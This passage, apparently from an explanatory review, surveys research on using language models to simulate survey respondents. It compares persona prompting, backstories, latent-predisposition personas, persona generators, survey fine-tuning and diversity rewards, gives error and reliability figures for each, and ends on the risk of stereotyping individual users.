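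For surveys, asking a model once for the distribution of answers can be more accurate than having it simulate people one at a time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compared the two methods on 100 Pew questions, using GPT-4o. It measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey. The error was 0.46 when 100 personas answered each question and 0.22 when the model estimated the share choosing each option. The personas did badly partly because their answers hardly varied. In a smaller test that repeated each combination of persona and question 50 times, 57% of the combinations produced the same answer every time.

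The estimate takes one request instead of 100, but it contains no individual people, so it can't show which opinions go together. It also may not work as well for groups, since in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the probabilities Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated greatly exaggerated the influence of demographics.

When a simulation needs an answer from each person, the same paper suggests varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. The model also got the direction of the gap between Democrats and Republicans right on 76% of questions, up from 64%. The researchers conclude that the added variation is not just noise. That seems right for the parties, whose averages improve when the errors of different formats cancel out. But an individual persona's answer now depends partly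 on which format it happened to receive, which has nothing to do with the person.

### More detailed people

A backstory replaces a list of facts with a first-person account of someone's life. In a 2024 method called Anthology, a model writes backstories in reply to "Tell me about yourself". Software then estimates each narrator's demographics and matches the backstories to the survey participants they fit best.

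Adding detail to personas doesn't guarantee a more realistic population. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated Koreans with respondents to a real survey. On a question about environmental priorities, 68% of the real people took one side. The share of simulated people who took that side was 100% with no persona in the prompt, 95% with demographics and 90% with a full persona. Across 110 comparisons between groups on several questions, the full personas matched the direction of the real gap 49 times and reversed it 51 times.

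In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested whether backstories and similar remedies create realistic people or only add noise. They used three US political surveys and gave each persona a real participant's demographics, party and ideology. Without any remedy, the simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. The newest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had the worst result, and party also explained 7.6 times as much of the variation among its simulated people as among real people.

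The main measure compares the correlation between every pair of questions with the real one:

error = √[sum over all pairs of (simulated correlation − real correlation)²]

The second measure, reliability, shows whether a persona gives the same answer twice:

reliability = variance between personas / (variance between personas + variance between one persona's repeated answers)

The table gives the results for Qwen3.8 27B on a 14-question survey, which most participants retook ten days later. Bang and colleagues first adjusted every simulation to match the real totals within each party, so the methods differ mainly in how answers to different questions relate to each other.

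| Who answers | Correlation error | Reliability (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Random draws from each party's totals, no model | 1.97 | 0.13 |
| Personas with demographics and politics | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| The same, told that people hold mixed views | 1.52 | 0.44 |
| The same, at a higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| Life-story backstories | 1.46 | 0.43 |
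| Anthology | 1.87 | 0.59 |
| Life-story backstories, made consistent | 2.29 | 0.99 |
| Latent-predisposition personas | 1.68 | 0.95 |

Fourteen questions make 91 pairs, so an error of 1.46 means that a typical correlation was off by about 0.15, compared with 0.12 between two samples of real people. This low error, which makes life stories look like the best remedy, depends on the personas answering inconsistently. Real people switched sides on 8% of answers over ten days, while the simulated people in the main comparison switched on 15% to 18% between two runs. Random answering pulls correlations towards zero, which looks like an improvement when they were too high to begin with. When the researchers made the life-story personas answer consistently, their error rose to 2.29, worse than that of the program with no model.

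Latent-predisposition personas instead add lasting differences between people. Software randomly assigns each persona a level of interest in politics, a weight for each of six values, and a tendency to be more liberal or conservative than their party on particular issues. Personas with little interest in politics depart from their party most often, as political scientists have found among real voters. One persona, for example, is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics and judges each issue by gut feeling. The software then makes the answers more consistent, in effect lowering the temperature to 0.15, and adjusts them to match real party totals.

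At 90% of human reliability, this method had the lowest correlation error in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. On the survey in the table, its error with Qwen at that level was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative. But the added traits are random, so they can make a population more realistic without making any persona more like the participant it is based on. The method also needs real survey totals, ideally for each party. Its group comparisons are between American parties, not countries or ethnic groups.

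The best remedy evidently depends on the model. On Qwen, much of the benefit didn't require the model to interpret the traits. Adding the same random differences directly to the answer probabilities gave an error of 1.74 at human-level reliability, nearly as good as the full method. This shortcut barely helped on Gemma 4. On GPT-6.1 Sol, telling the model that people hold mixed views gave a lower error than the new personas did, 1.91 against 2.22, after the adjustment for party.

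An ordinary statistical program can also match the best language models when some real data are available. *Plausible but Not Valid*, which Bang and colleagues cite, compared 37 models with a Gaussian copula, a program that learns how often people give each answer and how answers to different questions are related. The data came from 263 Lithuanian employees. On a combined score for properties such as spread, correlations and group differences, the best model got 0.81, the copula 0.82 and the employees' own answers 0.89. Neither telling the models to avoid bias nor showing them examples of real people's answers closed the gap. A program trained on the models' answers to predict real employees' responses had an average R-squared of −0.14, which is worse than always guessing the average response. Training on real answers gave 0.28.

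Persona generators aim instead to include every kind of person at least once. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly rewrite the program that creates personas, and kept the versions whose personas gave the widest range of answers. The best program first places each persona on scales relevant to the topic, such as budget or dietary preferences, then writes a description to match.

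On a personality test, 100 personas generated by the program covered 63% of the range of real answers, and 98% of the personas fell within that range. Personas based on US population statistics covered 52%, while a fresh sample of real people covered 91%. In a simulated test of a relocation service, the generated personas found 79% of the known complaints, compared with 54% for the personas based on US statistics. Developing the program took about 25 million model calls, but using it takes little compute.

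This is probably the most useful of these methods for finding unusual customers. In a test of a food delivery service, for example, the personas included older people who needed to order by landline. But a population built for coverage gives rare people too much weight. Paglieri and colleagues point out that a researcher can resample it to match any target population, but the researcher must first know how common each kind of person is, which is often what a survey is meant to find out. They measured coverage of the whole population, not accuracy for demographic groups.

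### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning on survey results teaches a model how often each group gives each answer. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 American groups. For every question and group, they trained the model to minimise

loss = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]

where p(y) is the share of the group that gave answer y and q(y) is the model's probability for it. If a group splits 60 to 40, the loss is zero when the model also says 60 to 40, and about 1.18 when it says 99 to 1. Preference tuning could reward that 99 to 1 split, as the earlier example showed, whereas this training penalises it.

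On questions about new topics, the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers fell from 0.173 to 0.106 for Llama 2 7B, and from 0.138 to 0.094 for Llama 3 70B. Guessing that every option is equally popular scored 0.178, so the smaller model was originally barely better than that guess. Two samples of real people differed by 0.031. The paper reports a 32% to 46% reduction in error on this test, but its main table implies 32% to 40%.

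Survey fine-tuning also has better evidence across groups than the other remedies. For Llama 2 7B, training closed 38% to 54% of the gap between prompting and the human limit for each of the 22 groups. It worked about as well for groups missing from the training data, closing 55% of the gap for people under 30 and 44% for those aged 65 and over. The trained model's answers also varied with education level roughly as real people's do, which the original model's did not.

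The main drawback is the amount of data needed. A quarter of the training set gave 72% to 78% of the benefit, but Suh and colleagues estimate that reducing the distance to 0.07 would take 25 times as much data as they had, or about 80,000 questions for the same number of groups. The models are also old. Because the training used only group totals, it can't teach a model which answers the same person tends to give together.

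Some other fine-tuned models rarely beat even a simple baseline. *Population Fidelity* compared models with a baseline that gives every demographic group the centre of the survey's answers. Models fine-tuned for Germany never beat it in 48 comparisons within Germany, and models fine-tuned for Mexico beat it once in 48 within Mexico. Across all the models and settings, 134 of 164 combinations captured some of the pattern of differences between groups, but only seven estimated the groups' opinions more accurately than the baseline.

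*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures accuracy as the number of people from a group that a pollster would have to interview to be equally accurate. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, using the overall result for every group was worth 36 interviews per group. On newer polls divided by party, three small open models were worth 3 to 9 interviews, below a baseline of 11, even when the prompt included the overall result. Qwen3.8 27B was worth 20.

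Fine-tuning can also create too much variety. Williams and colleagues found that models trained on each group's forum posts often overstated how much its members disagreed. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, the trained models' pattern of correlations between topics had no relation to the real one, scoring −0.02 where 1 is a perfect match. Persona prompts scored 0.24.

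A simulator that matches the distribution may still be poor at distinguishing individuals. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), the best fine-tuned simulator had a correlation score of 0.37 across all 1,392 respondents, but only 0.17 among conservatives, 0.22 among liberals and 0.29 among independents. Part of the overall score probably came from telling these political groups apart.

An easier remedy is to adjust the spread of answers after the model has generated them. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* found that answers varied more when personas were given stated values than when they were given only a country, but still much less than real people's answers. The researchers then widened the distribution of answers to each question without changing its average, using real data from the other questions to decide by how much. This improves the shape of the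 distribution but adds no information about who disagrees.

### Rewarding variety during training

Developers could also change preference tuning so that it removes less variety. *PRISM* (2026), a paper unrelated to the conversation dataset of the same name, lists methods that reward rare outcomes or differences in meaning. DARLING, a 2025 method, combines a reward for quality with one for differing in meaning from other replies to the same request. This makes training more expensive, because the developer needs several replies to each request and a way to judge whether they differ.

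Such a reward encourages variety regardless of what people think. Suppose a model gives ten equally good replies, eight expressing view A and two expressing view B, and each reply is rewarded for the share of the other nine that express a different view. An A reply differs from two of them and a B reply from eight, so a B reply gets four times the reward, and training pushes the model towards B until the two views are equally common. An even split may be ideal for story plots. But if 80% of people hold view A, training has made the model's proportions less accurate while raising its diversity score.

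*PRISM* also mentions "mass-covering divergences", which discourage a model from dropping answers. The loss that Suh and colleagues used is one of these, and it is infinite if the model never gives an answer that 8% of people give. The penalty in ordinary preference tuning compares the distributions in the opposite direction. If the tuned model drops an answer that had a probability of 8% and keeps the rest in proportion, the penalty is only ln(1/0.92), or about 0.08, before multiplication by β. A small gain in reward can outweigh that. A mass-covering loss preserves whatever distribution the developer chooses as the target, so the model reproduces groups' real opinions only if the target contains them.

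Better preference data, like the ratings from the five-country study of everyday replies, could supply that target. Collecting it is expensive because each group needs enough raters, and they need to see replies that really differ. More representative data also won't help much if the developer pools it into one reward. The developer has to keep track of who preferred what, then either preserve the proportions of those preferences or give different groups different replies.

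### When better imitation becomes stereotyping

If a developer makes a model reply differently to different groups, the model can stereotype users even when it imitates each group accurately. A pollster can use an accurate estimate of how many members of a group support a policy, but a chatbot that treats every member as a supporter will be wrong about those who aren't. More accurate training data can't fix this, because the mistake is applying a group's distribution to an individual.

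Training data can also teach a model a group's prejudices. The trained models that Williams and colleagues tested came from OpinionGPT, whose makers built it to make social biases visible. A company that used the same technique to serve a group would risk repeating that group's biases to its members.

Models don't always exaggerate the effect of a demographic label. In the Lithuanian study, changing a persona's role at work, such as from employee to manager, moved the models' answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing its education level moved them by 0.33, less than the real 0.44. These differences are roughly the right size for simulating a workforce, but most managers still differ from the average manager. An assistant helping a particular manager would do better to ask what they want than to infer it from their job.
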